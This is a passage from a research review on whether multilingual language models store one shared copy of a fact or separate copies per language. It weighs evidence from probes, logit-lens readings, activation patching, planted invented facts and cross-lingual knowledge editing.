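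The 95 to 98 percent figure applies to facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they choose training text. We can't assume it holds for facts like the Nigerian statistics in the previous section, which recent models mostly got wrong even in English.

### Whether the test supplies the answer

Each of these methods gives the model or the researcher something that a plain question doesn't. The page text about Love and Money might make Paterson easier to guess, and a probe, as noted earlier, may have learned to do the task itself.

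In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) wrote the first token of the correct answer into the model's reply as a minimal hint, then let the model continue. In 16 open-weight models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers to English questions whose answers were longer than one token. However, the hint itself gives some information, since someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P might guess Paris without knowing it.

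To measure how much of the effect came from the information in the hint, the researchers also gave models the start of a wrong answer of the same type that the model had considered about as likely, such as L for London. They used questions where the correct start was not among the model's own likely openings. Models abandoned their original answer about equally often under either hint, but they continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67 percent of the questions, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. If a model that has the fact always favours the correct start and a model without it does so half the time, the models recognised the answer in about 20 to 33 percent of these questions. So some of the corrected errors were recall failures, but on these hard questions the hint may explain many of the others.

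Another check is whether a probe finds knowledge where there should be none. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model a list of moves on a grid and asked whether a stated final position was right. When the paths were too long for the model to follow, their probe scored 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the probe was evidently not working out the path itself. But when the same team had models write out logical conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness as well as the probes did or better, so a probe can succeed by picking up on how an answer looks.

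Neither check shows whether the fact appeared in the model's training text. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the training text. For facts about names that occur exactly once in that text, the probe scored 84 percent, while the models expressed only 54 percent of the facts in their answers. The two percentages measure different things, so the 30-point gap is not the share of facts that the models store but do not state. The gap was smaller in larger models.

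### Recognition is weaker than knowledge

*LUMOS* also includes multiple-choice questions about events after March 2025, which the models could not have learned about in training. It excludes every question that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly in 11 attempts without seeing the options. When given the options, the models still chose correctly 33 to 44 percent of the time, even though they had no stored fact to recognise.

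Answer options help a model in ways that have little to do with whether it has stored the fact being tested. A model that has stored the fact that James Grant and Stuart Kerr came from Friends Again can rule them out for Love and Money and guess between the other two names. If it guesses independently each time, it will get a majority of eight responses right about 36 percent of the time. Picking the answers to reversed facts from a list is therefore weaker evidence that models store those facts in both directions. This is a smaller problem for the 95 to 98 percent figure, since the encoding test offers no options.

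### Facts lost at the last step

Villuri and colleagues raise a different objection, that much of the knowledge researchers call hidden is visible in the model's output scores. They asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from given premises. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered yes to all 1,200 questions, though the correct answer to half of them was no. A probe on its hidden states scored 0.96 at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one about 96% of the time.

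The difference between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well, at 0.89. The "yes" score was always higher, but its lead was larger for valid conclusions. Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as yes only if the lead exceeded a fixed amount. This raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without access to hidden states. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to about 0.01.

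This is a good reason to compare any probe with the model's output scores before calling a fact hidden. Gekhman and colleagues made that comparison, and a misplaced cut-off can't explain their result, because *K* depends only on the order of the answers, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score. Still, the external score based on replying "True" was the best in every setting, and it is the reason Llama's gap is only 14 percent. Much of what Llama 3 8B fails to write can thus be recovered by asking it to judge an answer and reading the probabilities. For Gemma, the output scores miss far more. Villuri and colleagues tested logic and grid problems in English, with models of at most 8 billion parameters, so their small remaining gap may not hold for stored facts.

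### From English to other languages

Suppose a model reliably names Ottawa as Canada's capital in English, in several wordings and without being given options, but says Toronto in Swahili. The English answers are good evidence that the fact is in the weights. Calderon and colleagues found that in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases a model knew a fact without thinking but failed the encoding test. The model therefore very probably stores the fact but cannot access it when asked in Swahili.

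That does not rule out either the uneven-access view or the separate-beliefs view. Whether languages share a stored fact is a separate question that requires evidence from inside the models.

A model's failure to answer a question in Swahili may also have nothing to do with the language. If strong models fail to recall about 30 percent of the Wikipedia facts they store when asked in English, they will fail to recall many in any language, especially when the facts are rare or the questions are reversed. Attributing the failure to Swahili requires a comparison with the same question in English, asked in the same direction. Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question in English had no significant effect, but reversing it made a clear difference. They didn't vary the language, so their results don't show whether switching to Swahili is more like rewording a question or reversing it.

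Sok and colleagues tested other languages, and the one-token hint raised accuracy for every model in all seven. For Llama 3.1 70B, the net gain equaled 43 percent of its errors in English, 21 percent in Arabic and 16 percent in Russian. A first token in Russian is often a single letter, so the hint reveals less of the answer. The smaller gains don't mean the model has fewer stored facts to recover in Arabic or Russian.

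Increasing model size alone may not solve the problem. Romanou and colleagues found that larger open-weight models did better on exam questions whose answers don't depend on place, but found no reliable evidence of a narrower gap between their scores in English and in the original language. This fits the finding that size improves storage more than recall, although multiple-choice questions test only recognition.

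To run the encoding test in Swahili, researchers could give the model a Swahili text about Canada that stops just before the name of the capital. If the model wrote Ottawa, that would show it can retrieve the fact in Swahili, and its wrong answer to the question alone would be a recall failure like those in English. If it wrote Toronto again, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have misread the Swahili text or stored the fact in a form that it can retrieve only in English.

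## Evidence that languages share one stored fact

To test whether the English and Swahili questions about Canada use the same stored fact, researchers look inside open-weight models for signs that the right city appears during a computation that produces the wrong answer. They also copy parts of an English computation into a computation in another language to see whether those parts still work.

### One recall, layer by layer

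Wang and colleagues built a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, covering 20 relations such as capital, continent, manufacturer and religion. They tested Llama 2 7B in 12 of the languages and BLOOM 560M, a much smaller multilingual model, in seven. English made up about 90 percent of Llama 2's training text and 31 percent of BLOOM's. Every question ended with "The answer is:" in its own language, and the team followed the hidden state at the last token.

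Their main measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For example, they would compare the hidden state for a Korean question about Canada's capital with those for three English questions: the same question, one about Spain's capital, and one about Spain's official language.

Around layer 9 in both models, similarity with the question about Spain's language drops, while similarity with both questions about capitals stays high. By then the hidden state reflects that the question asks for a capital, but not yet which country's. From layer 12 in Llama 2 and layer 15 in BLOOM, similarity with the question about Spain's capital drops too. The similarity between the two versions of the Canada question stays at around 0.8, and under the logit lens, the right answer rises in the ranking of possible next words, both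 in English and in the language of the question. Near the final layer, the two versions become less similar, and the English name falls in the ranking while the name in the question's language keeps rising.

| Stage | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | BLOOM 560M (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what the question asks for | from about layer 9 | from about layer 9 |
| Finding the answer | layers 12 to 28 | layers 15 to 19 |
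| Putting the answer into the question's language | from layer 28 | from layer 19 |

The order in which the questions separate is better evidence than the figure of 0.8. All the questions end in the same phrase, and in most languages Llama 2 encodes the final colon as the same token, so the states start out alike before the model has processed anything about Canada. The gap that opens at layer 12, by contrast, depends on which country the question names. But two separate copies of a fact could have the same effect on the hidden state, so similar states don't prove that the languages share one copy.

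### Right answers that turn into wrong ones

Wang and colleagues then looked at questions that a model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. On average, the right answer rose in the ranking through the middle layers much as it did when the model answered correctly, and the wrong answer overtook it only in the last layers. Their examples from Llama 2 include a Spanish question about the capital of the Kingdom of the Netherlands, a Korean one about Texas and a Ukrainian one about Guyana. In each of these, the English name of the right city ranked first in some layers, but the model then wrote something else.

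Such a case is hard to describe without saying that the model had the answer. But Wang and colleagues chose the examples, and the rest of their evidence is averages, which can mislead here. A word can rise from 10,000th place to 50th and still not be close to what the model would write. They don't report what share of the wrong answers fit the pattern.

### A repair that contains none of the missing facts

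If the last layers spoil good answers, skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a single linear step,

*h*_N ≈ *W h*_n + *b*,

where *h*_n is the hidden state at a late layer *n*, *h*_N is the state at the last layer, and *W* and *b* are a table and a list of numbers fitted separately for each language. They fitted these on 25 questions per relation that the model already answered correctly, so the step couldn't contain the facts that the model was getting wrong. This comes close to the test described at the start, a repair with nothing about Canada in it. In the team's own illustration, the shortcut changes Llama 2's Chinese answer from Toronto to Ottawa.

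Average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 percent in Llama 2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 percent in BLOOM, so errors fell by about a sixth in Llama 2 and a seventh in BLOOM. Consistency between languages rose by five or six points in both.

The shortcut also improved accuracy on English questions, from 81.4 to 85.1 percent in Llama 2 and from 46.8 to 58.2 percent in BLOOM, the largest gain in any of BLOOM's seven languages. English answers don't need translating out of English, so a good part of what the shortcut repairs can't be translation. The shortcut also starts at layer 30 in Llama 2 and layer 21 in BLOOM, two layers after the change of language has begun. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because the team chose a scaling constant for each language to maximise accuracy and describes no separate set of facts for choosing it. The experiment is good evidence that the last layers lose answers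 the model had reached, but weaker evidence that they lose them in translation.

### How often the answer was there

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish by giving it sentences to complete, such as "The main religion in Thailand is". Outside English, the model got 21.3 percent right and made 1,877 errors. In 407 of those errors (21.7 percent), the logit lens showed the right English answer as the top word at layer 21, but the model failed to produce it in the language of the question.

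The share varies by layer. Calculated from the counts that Lu and colleagues give for each layer, it is 12 percent at layer 20, between 23 and 25 percent at layers 22 to 25, and 51 percent at layer 26. The jump at layer 26 is difficult to interpret, partly because their matching rule accepts any token that occurs somewhere in the right answer, so "B" would count as a match for "Buddhism".

The lens also misses some answers that the model gets right. In 123 of the model's 508 correct answers outside English, about a quarter, the English answer was not on top at layer 21. Those answers may never have taken an English form, or the lens may have failed to pick it up. Either way, failing to find the English answer with the lens is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

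The model also got only about 61 percent of the English questions right on the held-out test data, and Lu and colleagues don't describe removing the facts that it missed. If that rate holds for the whole set, up to half of the 1,877 errors concern facts that the model also gets wrong in English, and nothing suggests that it knew those. Among the errors on facts that it states correctly in English, the answer was visible at layer 21 in at most 43 percent.

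This probably explains most of the apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, who looked only at errors where the English answer was right. Their typical case, in which the model finds the answer and then loses it, accounts for a minority of the errors in Lu and colleagues' data. "It knew" can mean that the model had already found the answer, which was true in perhaps a fifth to two fifths of the relevant errors. It can also mean that the model had the fact somewhere in its weights, which was true more often, if a right answer in English is enough to show it.

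When asked directly, the model correctly translated 56 percent of the answers lost late. Lu and colleagues took the average hidden state during translation requests, subtracted the average during factual questions, and added the difference at layer 21. Accuracy outside English rose from 20 to 31.5 percent on the test facts. They used the same difference for every language and relation, so it contained no information specific to Thailand.

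### The errors where no answer appeared

The other 78 percent matter more for the uneven-access view, because a model that never finds the answer might have no connection from Chinese to the fact. Lu and colleagues found signs of a connection that the model wasn't using. For each relation, they identified the five *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, that mattered most for answering in English, and switched them off while the model answered in other languages. Accuracy dropped significantly where the model had been getting the answer right, but barely changed where it had been getting it wrong.

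A correct answer in French or Korean seems to rely on the same mechanism as the English one, and a wrong answer often doesn't use it. This is better evidence for a shared fact than any reading of the middle layers, because it depends only on what happens to the output.

The team then tried to reactivate the model's English machinery. They averaged hidden states from prompts that included five worked examples, and added this average at layer 3 when they asked the model a question without examples. The right English answer appeared inside the model for 52 percent of non-English questions, up from 29 percent, and final accuracy rose from 20 to 39 percent. In Chinese, accuracy rose from 2 to 36 percent. With the average added, switching off the English heads once again made the answers worse.

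The model may have got some of the recovered facts right by luck, without having stored them. The relations include the colours of objects, the main religions of countries and the classes of animals, where a few answers cover many questions. A model that previously continued the sentence with an irrelevant word and now reliably names a religion will be right quite often, even if it has stored nothing about the country. Chinese accuracy of 2 percent on questions as easy as Canada's official language also suggests that the model was often not attempting an answer, or at least not in the next token, which was the only one tested. English accuracy rose from 61 to 72 percent with the same addition. A comparison with always giving the most common answer for each relation would help to separate recall from luck.

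### Moving part of one computation into another

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of sharing. The researchers patched activations from an English question into a question in another language, at the last token only, in three multilingual models: XGLM 7.5B, EuroLLM 9B and mT5-xl (3.7 billion parameters).

For example, the English sentence might be "France's capital is" and the Spanish one "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). If the state copied from the English sentence already contained the answer, the model would write "Paris". Over a range of layers it instead wrote "Berlin", in the English spelling rather than the Spanish "Berlín". The copied state must have carried something like a request for a capital, in English, which the model applied to Germany, the country in the Spanish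 sentence. The Spanish word for Germany evidently led to a representation that works with an English request.

In another version, the two sentences were about the same country, but one asked for its capital and the other for its official language. The team copied the state from "France's capital is" into "El idioma oficial de Francia es". At some layers, this made XGLM and EuroLLM write "París", the Spanish spelling, so the state copied at those layers held the request for a capital but not yet the language of the reply. From both results, Fierro and colleagues conclude that in these two models the relation reaches the last token first, then the language, and the model extracts the answer only after that. In mT5, which is built differently, the relation and the language arrive at about the same layers.

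That order suggests that this model looks up the answer as a word in a particular language from the start, rather than finding it in a common form and translating it at the end. The models may really differ, since EuroLLM was trained on 35 languages and Llama 2 almost entirely on English. For the Canada case, the finding means that languages can share the representations of Canada and of "capital of" while the step that retrieves the city is specific to Swahili. A wrong answer could arise at that step, possibly from a separate copy of the fact.

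Fierro and colleagues used only questions that the models answered correctly, and always copied from English. A natural next test for the Canada case is to copy the English request into a Swahili question that the model gets wrong. If the output changed to Ottawa, the Swahili word for Canada would have been enough for the model to retrieve the right city.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, mixed hidden states instead of swapping them. They took the state for "the capital of Canada" in English and the state for the same phrase in Dutch, and formed

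α *h*(Dutch) + (1 − α) *h*(English),

with α between 0 and 1. If each state is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, the mixture keeps Ottawa whole and blends only the languages. They did this for capital cities in four languages. Accuracy stayed between the accuracies of the two languages, and only the language of the answer changed, with a leaning towards English.

Getting the right answer from a mixture of two languages' states is weaker evidence of a shared fact when the states are mixed near the output. There, the model scores each word with a weighted sum of the numbers in its final state. If two final states both give "Ottawa" the highest score, any mixture of them does too, whether or not the languages share anything in earlier layers. Ottawa, like many capitals, is spelled the same in English, Dutch, German and French. The result is more convincing for mixtures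 made in earlier layers, and for cities such as Vienna whose names differ between languages.

Schut and colleagues also corrupted the question, then restored one hidden state at a time to see which ones recovered the answer. These states were in similar layers across languages. This is consistent with one stored fact, but separate copies could also be in similar layers.

### Names as the way in

A model can use a shared fact about Canada only if it recognises the name used in the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, using the 2,619 facts from Wang and colleagues and 12 models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each pair of languages, they asked each model to translate the subjects of the facts, such as Canada, and the answers, such as Ottawa. They compared the results with the model's consistency, the number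 of facts it got right in both languages divided by the number it got right in at least one.

Across the 136 language pairs, the correlation between translating subjects and consistency was above 0.7 in every model, and the correlation between translating answers and consistency was above 0.5. Consistency was also almost always lower than the score for translating answers, as one would expect if a model must be able to write a name in both languages to give that name as an answer in both.

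Correlations like these don't show that names cause the inconsistency, because a model trained on little text in a language will be bad at both names and facts in that language. Liu and colleagues also ran a better test, putting the subject's English name into questions in other languages. Accuracy and consistency both rose substantially, most of all in models trained mainly on English. Adding "Canada" to a Swahili question about the country's capital doesn't reveal that the answer is Ottawa. If the answer improves, the model could already do everything else the question required, and its difficulty was recognising "Kanada".

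The English name could also be retrieving a separate English copy of the fact, which the Swahili name doesn't retrieve. Adding the English name would then raise accuracy just as it would if the languages shared one stored fact. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against the view that the model doesn't know the facts that improve, but much weaker evidence against separate copies.

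Full translation is a cruder way to supply the name, and it can make answers worse. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to put questions into English and the answers back into the original language. Llama 2's average accuracy fell from 71 to 54 percent, which they attributed to badly translated names. Lu and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B translate questions itself and answer in English. It mistranslated a Chinese question about the original language of the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* as one about the cathedral, and answered "Latin."

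### Whether the inner language is an artefact

Researchers in this area often claim that multilingual models "think in English", and Schut and colleagues argue for a version of this. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word showed up in the middle layers. For Mandarin, it did for 71 percent of the words from Gemma 2 27B and 41 percent of those from Aya 23 35B, a model trained on 23 languages. English equivalents showed up far more often for nouns and verbs than for words like "the" and "and".

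They also steered the models towards a topic by adding vectors to the hidden states. When the models wrote in a language other than English, vectors derived from English sentences generally still worked better than vectors derived from sentences in that language. They argue that the source language shouldn't matter if all languages share one representation. Other researchers interpret similar evidence as a sign of a language-neutral space that happens to lie close to English.

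Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, question the probing method. They compared three ways of identifying a language from the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first was the plain logit lens. The second, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer before reading the words. The third doesn't use words and instead finds the language whose typical hidden states are closest to a given state.

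On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the plain lens gave English much more weight than the other methods did. In Llama 3.1, it showed a strong English signal at layers where the distance-based method already favoured the language of the question. This disagreement persisted throughout training in the two model families that Bayazit and colleagues could check. For Apertus, the most multilingual model they tested, all the methods gave English little weight. The researchers say they cannot tell which reading, if any, reflects what the model is doing, and they didn't test interventions.

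This weakens the general claim that models work in English, but a narrower claim about Llama 2 holds up better. When Llama 2 translated between two languages other than English, the plain lens still gave the English word a fairly high probability. That probability was lower in Aya 23 and lower again in Apertus. If the English were only an artifact of the lens, its probability would be unlikely to follow the mix of languages in each model's training data so closely.

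The criticism does less damage to the evidence about facts. A lens that leans towards English will show "Ottawa" in English when the model's state is neutral between languages, but this leaning doesn't explain why it shows Ottawa rather than Toronto. Wang and colleagues' examples, and Lu and colleagues' 407 errors in which the right answer appeared inside the model, still suggest that information about the right answer was present. They no longer support the further claim that the model held the answer in English and then translated it. The criticism doesn't affect the patching results, the effect of switching off the English heads or the gains from adding an English name, because none of these use the lens to decide whether an answer is right.

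An English and a Swahili question could reach the same fact whether the common space is neutral or leans towards English, so the difference matters little to whether a model has one belief or several. Only a model that works separately in the language of each question would count against sharing, and the patching results make that unlikely for the questions that models get right. The results are weaker evidence about the wrong answers, which are the ones in dispute. Whether such a shared representation amounts to a belief is a separate question.

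### The size of the models

Nearly all of these results come from small open-weight models, with 0.56 to 13 billion parameters, that fail often. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 lost little accuracy on the British and American questions in *NaijaFacts*, so the remaining errors in such models may have other causes. Outsiders can't check this, because swapping hidden states requires access to the weights.

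Schut and colleagues worked with the largest models in this group, up to Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, all from 2024. They suspect that larger models share less between languages because they have room for more language-specific representations. If so, the case for one stored fact would weaken as models grow. Their results on this are mixed. Aya 23, at half the size of Llama 3.1 70B, put the fewest words through English, which suggests that the languages in the training text matter at least as much as size. But a model that goes through English less often may still share as much between languages, because the count of English words doesn't show whether the model uses a neutral common space or a separate one for each language.

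## Evidence that languages keep separate copies of a fact

If a model stores a fact once, learning it from English text should help the model answer in Arabic, and changing it in English should change the answer in every language. Both predictions often fail when researchers test them. These failures are the best evidence for the separate-beliefs view, which requires that the model's English answer "Ottawa" and its Swahili answer "Toronto" come from different stored information.

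### Planting invented facts

It is very hard to count how often ordinary training text states a real fact in each language. Gaber and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixing documents about them into the training text. They divided the facts into 16 groups, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 mentions in one language and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in the other. After training, they gave the models multiple-choice questions in both languages.

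To estimate what each mention was worth, they fitted a straight line across all the facts:

accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B + error,

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of mentions in languages A and B. The *cross-lingual equivalence score* from B to A is 100 × β_B / β_A, and the team averages the scores for the two directions. At 100 percent, a mention in the other language helps as much as one in the language of the question. At 0 it doesn't help at all.

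If every 100 Arabic mentions raise accuracy on Arabic questions by 5 points, and every 100 English mentions raise it by 0.05 points, the score is 100 × 0.05 / 5, or 1 percent. In that case, 1,000 English mentions help as much as ten Arabic ones. The smaller English–Arabic model's actual score was close to 1 percent.

| Training text | Score, 360 million parameters | Score, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
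| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| English, and Arabic rewritten word by word in English | 12.6% | 12.5% |

Uneven access could also produce a low score, since the model could store an English fact once and be unable to reach it from Arabic. But 12 of the 16 groups also appeared in Arabic, which should have given the model a way to reach the fact. If the Arabic and English mentions had built up the same stored fact, extra English mentions would have helped with Arabic questions. They barely did, so a model that met a fact in both languages had apparently learned it twice. The straight line is only an approximation, because each further mention of a fact adds less than the one before.

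### Two copies of English

Arabic and English differ in script, grammar, vocabulary, tokens per word, and what people write about. Any of these differences could explain a score of 0.9 percent, so Gaber and colleagues trained models on two "languages" that were both English. If "capital" is token 500 in the first copy, and the vocabulary has *V* tokens, it is token 500 + *V* in the second. The two copies have the same words in the same order but share no tokens.

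The score was −2.6 percent, and the team treats slightly negative scores as noise around zero. Giving both copies the same documents, apart from the invented facts, raised it only to −0.1 percent. The copies otherwise differed only in their tokens, so separate tokens are enough to keep facts separate. The result also rules out the explanation that the model is worse at one of the languages.

The models had learned much the same structure twice. A linear transformation could largely align the token vectors of one copy with those of the other, but the models had not matched each word with its counterpart. This confirms the earlier concern that separate copies can have similar internal representations.

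Matching tokens need to share much of their vectors before facts transfer between languages. When the team tied 20 percent of the numbers in each pair of matching token vectors, the score was 8.6 percent, and when they tied 50 percent, it was 82.7 percent. When they started each pair with identical vectors but let training change them freely, the score was 78.6 percent, so training had made some of the pairs diverge.

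No two real languages are this separate. English and Swahili, for example, share an alphabet, numerals and many names, including "Ottawa". Gaber and colleagues also made sure that no document appeared in both English and Arabic, whereas real training text contains many translations. However, swapping words between the languages within documents, which gives a model direct clues about which words match, raised the English–Arabic score to only 2.2 percent.

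Rewriting the Arabic text with English words, in Arabic word order, had a larger effect, raising the score to 12.6 percent. The same treatment raised the Russian score from 1.9 to 23.3 percent. With a shuffled dictionary, which shares tokens but not meanings, the Arabic score was 3.0 percent. Even with a shared vocabulary, most of the benefit of a mention did not transfer between languages, and the team has no full explanation for the remaining gap.

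### When the copies separate

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained tiny models of about two million parameters on the cities and years in which invented people were born and died. The two "languages" were sets of sentence templates that shared no tokens, but names, cities and years were spelled the same in both. Every model answered more than 99 percent of questions correctly in the language in which it had learned the fact, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent.

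Two of the models trained on the same facts, with half of the text in each language. One saw 8 percent of the facts in both languages and the other saw 30 percent. The team compared the models' hidden states at checkpoints saved during training. Early in training, around checkpoint 564, the 8 percent model's hidden states grouped more by language than by fact. That model never reached full accuracy across languages, while the 30 percent model did. The team saw the same early grouping by language in dozens of other models that transferred facts poorly.

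They measure the split with a *language unification score*, the average over facts of

sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X),

where X and Y are the model's hidden states for one fact in each language and sim is their average cosine similarity. If different wordings of a fact have a similarity of 0.9 within a language and 0.45 across languages, the score is 0.5. Across training runs, it had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. The share of facts that appeared in both languages also varied between runs and affects both numbers, so the correlation alone doesn't show that unified states cause transfer.

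Blum and colleagues changed the training text to find what causes the split. One factor is how well the language of a text predicts the answer. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model can reduce its early errors by recognizing the language before it learns any facts. Transfer was worst when the team added new facts that exaggerated such differences. It improved when they added the same facts in a way that evened out the differences, even if no fact appeared in both languages.

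The other factor is how easily a model can recognise the language. Models that read single letters transferred facts better than models that read whole words, which immediately identified the language. Putting one language's templates in capitals made the languages easy to distinguish again, and transfer got worse. Training ten times longer didn't improve it.

Swahili text probably mentions Nairobi and Dodoma far more often than Ottawa, which would favour separate copies of facts about capitals, while the shared alphabet would make separate copies less likely. A single model can also share some kinds of fact across languages and keep separate copies of others. One of the tiny models had perfect accuracy across languages on years but not on cities, although its accuracy within each language was perfect on both.

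### Changing a fact in one language

*Knowledge editing* changes a single fact in a trained model by rewriting a small part of its weights. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) used it to test whether languages share a stored copy of a fact. They took facts that a model answered correctly, edited each one in a single language so that the model gave a false answer, and checked whether the same false answer appeared in other languages. The tests covered 13 languages and used models with 7 billion parameters.

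Agreement between languages was weak evidence that they shared a stored fact. When BLOOM gave a fact correctly in one language, it also gave it correctly in a language with a different script 36 percent of the time on average, but only 8.4 percent of successful edits carried over between such languages. In Mistral, a model trained mainly on English, the corresponding figures for languages with the same script were 54.7 and 37.6 percent. Three editing methods gave similar patterns. Some edits carried over more often between scripts, such as BLOOM's Italian edits, 28 percent of which reached Hindi.

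For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 facts about subjects such as Chinese history and literature, paired each with a false answer, and then translated them into English. They used the editing method MEMIT to replace 1,000 of these facts in Llama 3 8B with the false answers. Edits made in Chinese scored 63 percent on Chinese questions and 20 percent on English ones. Edits made in English scored 75 percent on English questions and 44 percent on Chinese ones.

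MEMIT's edits probably did not carry over between English and Chinese in either direction, although the results look as if English edits partly reached Chinese. A second editing method, PMET, left the scores at 42 to 43 percent in Chinese and about 20 percent in English whichever language the team edited. The model probably gets those scores with no effective edit, which would explain the apparent transfer to Chinese.

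Hu and colleagues also edited each fact into the model in both languages at once, and the edits in each language worked about as well as they did alone. In their opening example, the Chinese and English edits give the same question different false answers, and the edited model gives the Chinese answer in Chinese and the English answer in English. The edits deliberately produce the pattern that the separate-beliefs view describes. This shows that a model's weights can hold contradictory answers for two languages, but not that ordinary training puts them there.

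Some edits do carry over to other languages. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, edited facts in Llama 3 8B and then asked about them in languages not used for the edits. The model gave the new answer to 56 percent of French questions, up from 32 percent before editing. The results for Spanish, English, German and Dutch were similar. In the team's main experiment, editing facts in the language of the question raised the score from 31 to 83 percent, so the gain in unedited languages was roughly half as large.

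All five of these languages use the Latin alphabet, so an edit could spread between them through shared spelling. In the team's example of an edit, that Carl Sagan worked at the BBC, the name and the answer are spelled the same in English and Spanish.

### Why edits stop at the language they were made in

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, analysed why edits made in one language fail to spread to others. The editing methods they studied treat part of a layer as a lookup table. A vector called the *key* represents the subject of the question, and the output for that key carries the answer. An English edit adds a change *r*₁ to the output at the English key. A Hindi question produces a different key, so its output changes by only a fraction of that, α*r*₁. The Hindi answer needs its own change, *r*₂, so the output is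 off by *r*₂ − α*r*₁.

The team splits *r*₂ into a part γ*r*₁, which points the same way as the English change, and a part *r*⊥ at right angles to it. The relative size of the miss is then

|*r*₂ − α*r*₁|² / |*r*₁|² = (γ − α)² + |*r*⊥|² / |*r*₁|².

For German in Llama 3.1 8B, γ is 0.470, α is 0.212 and |*r*⊥|/|*r*₁| is 0.913. The first term is about 0.07 and the second is about 0.83. Even if exactly the right amount of the English change carried over to German, over 90 percent of the miss would remain, because changing the German answer requires a change in a different direction.

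Verma and colleagues then trained the model to give matching subjects similar keys in different languages. The table shows the fraction of the English change that carried over to the other languages, and the percentage of edits after which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Language of the question | Fraction arriving, before | Fraction arriving, after | New answer favoured, before | New answer favoured, after |
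|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.858 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.618 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.517 | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.579 | 33.6% | 39.5% |

If languages differed only in how they reach a common fact, bringing the keys together should have made the edits work, but it made no difference for Hindi and worsened the results for German. A score near 50 percent may mean that nothing carried over, because a model that knows nothing about a fact in Hindi will favour each answer about half the time.

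The mismatch in direction isn't clear proof of separate copies, though. The method finds *r*₂ by searching for a change that makes the model write the new answer in Hindi, and part of that change may concern the Hindi word rather than the fact. A poor choice of layer doesn't fully explain the mismatch, since choosing the best layer separately for each of 82 facts still left |*r*⊥|/|*r*₁| between 0.77 and 0.80. But Verma and colleagues caution that the layer a method edits need not be where the model stores the fact, and that their results don't rule out shared representations.

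An edit that doesn't transfer between languages is weaker evidence than one that does. If a false answer installed in Italian also appears in Hindi, the edit must have changed something the two languages share. If it doesn't, the model may keep separate copies of the fact, or the edit may have changed only how the model gets from the Italian name to a shared fact.

### Fitting the two sets of results together

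The previous section described models that use the same attention heads to recall a fact in several languages, and an English request for a capital that produced "Berlin" when combined with "Alemania", the Spanish name for Germany. These results show that languages share a procedure for looking facts up, but Berlin could still be stored twice, once under "Germany" and once under "Alemania", with the same procedure reading both entries.

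Under this arrangement, where two languages spell a name the same way, text in either would add to one entry, and an edit in either would change it. That fits the edits that pass between French and Spanish, and the partial transfer in Blum and colleagues' models, which were trained on the same names in both languages. Where the names differ, the model would have to learn that they refer to the same thing. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

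Whether the model learns to connect the names across languages probably depends on how well known the fact is. Gaber and colleagues used invented facts that appeared only in their documents, whereas Canada's capital appears in encyclopedias, atlases and news stories in many languages, often as translations of one another. In Blum and colleagues' comparison, the model that saw 8 percent of its facts in both languages stored facts separately by language, and the one that saw 30 percent did not. Experiments with invented facts may therefore underestimate how much models share well-known facts across languages, while giving a fair picture of obscure ones.

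How often a fact appears in each language also matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed 1,197 real facts in 12 languages through the training of OLMo 7B, whose training text is public. They counted the documents that contained both the subject and the answer. The logarithm of that count correlated at 0.93 with the chance of a correct answer. If all languages shared one store, a fact that is common in English should be easy to recall in Greek even if it is rare in Greek text.

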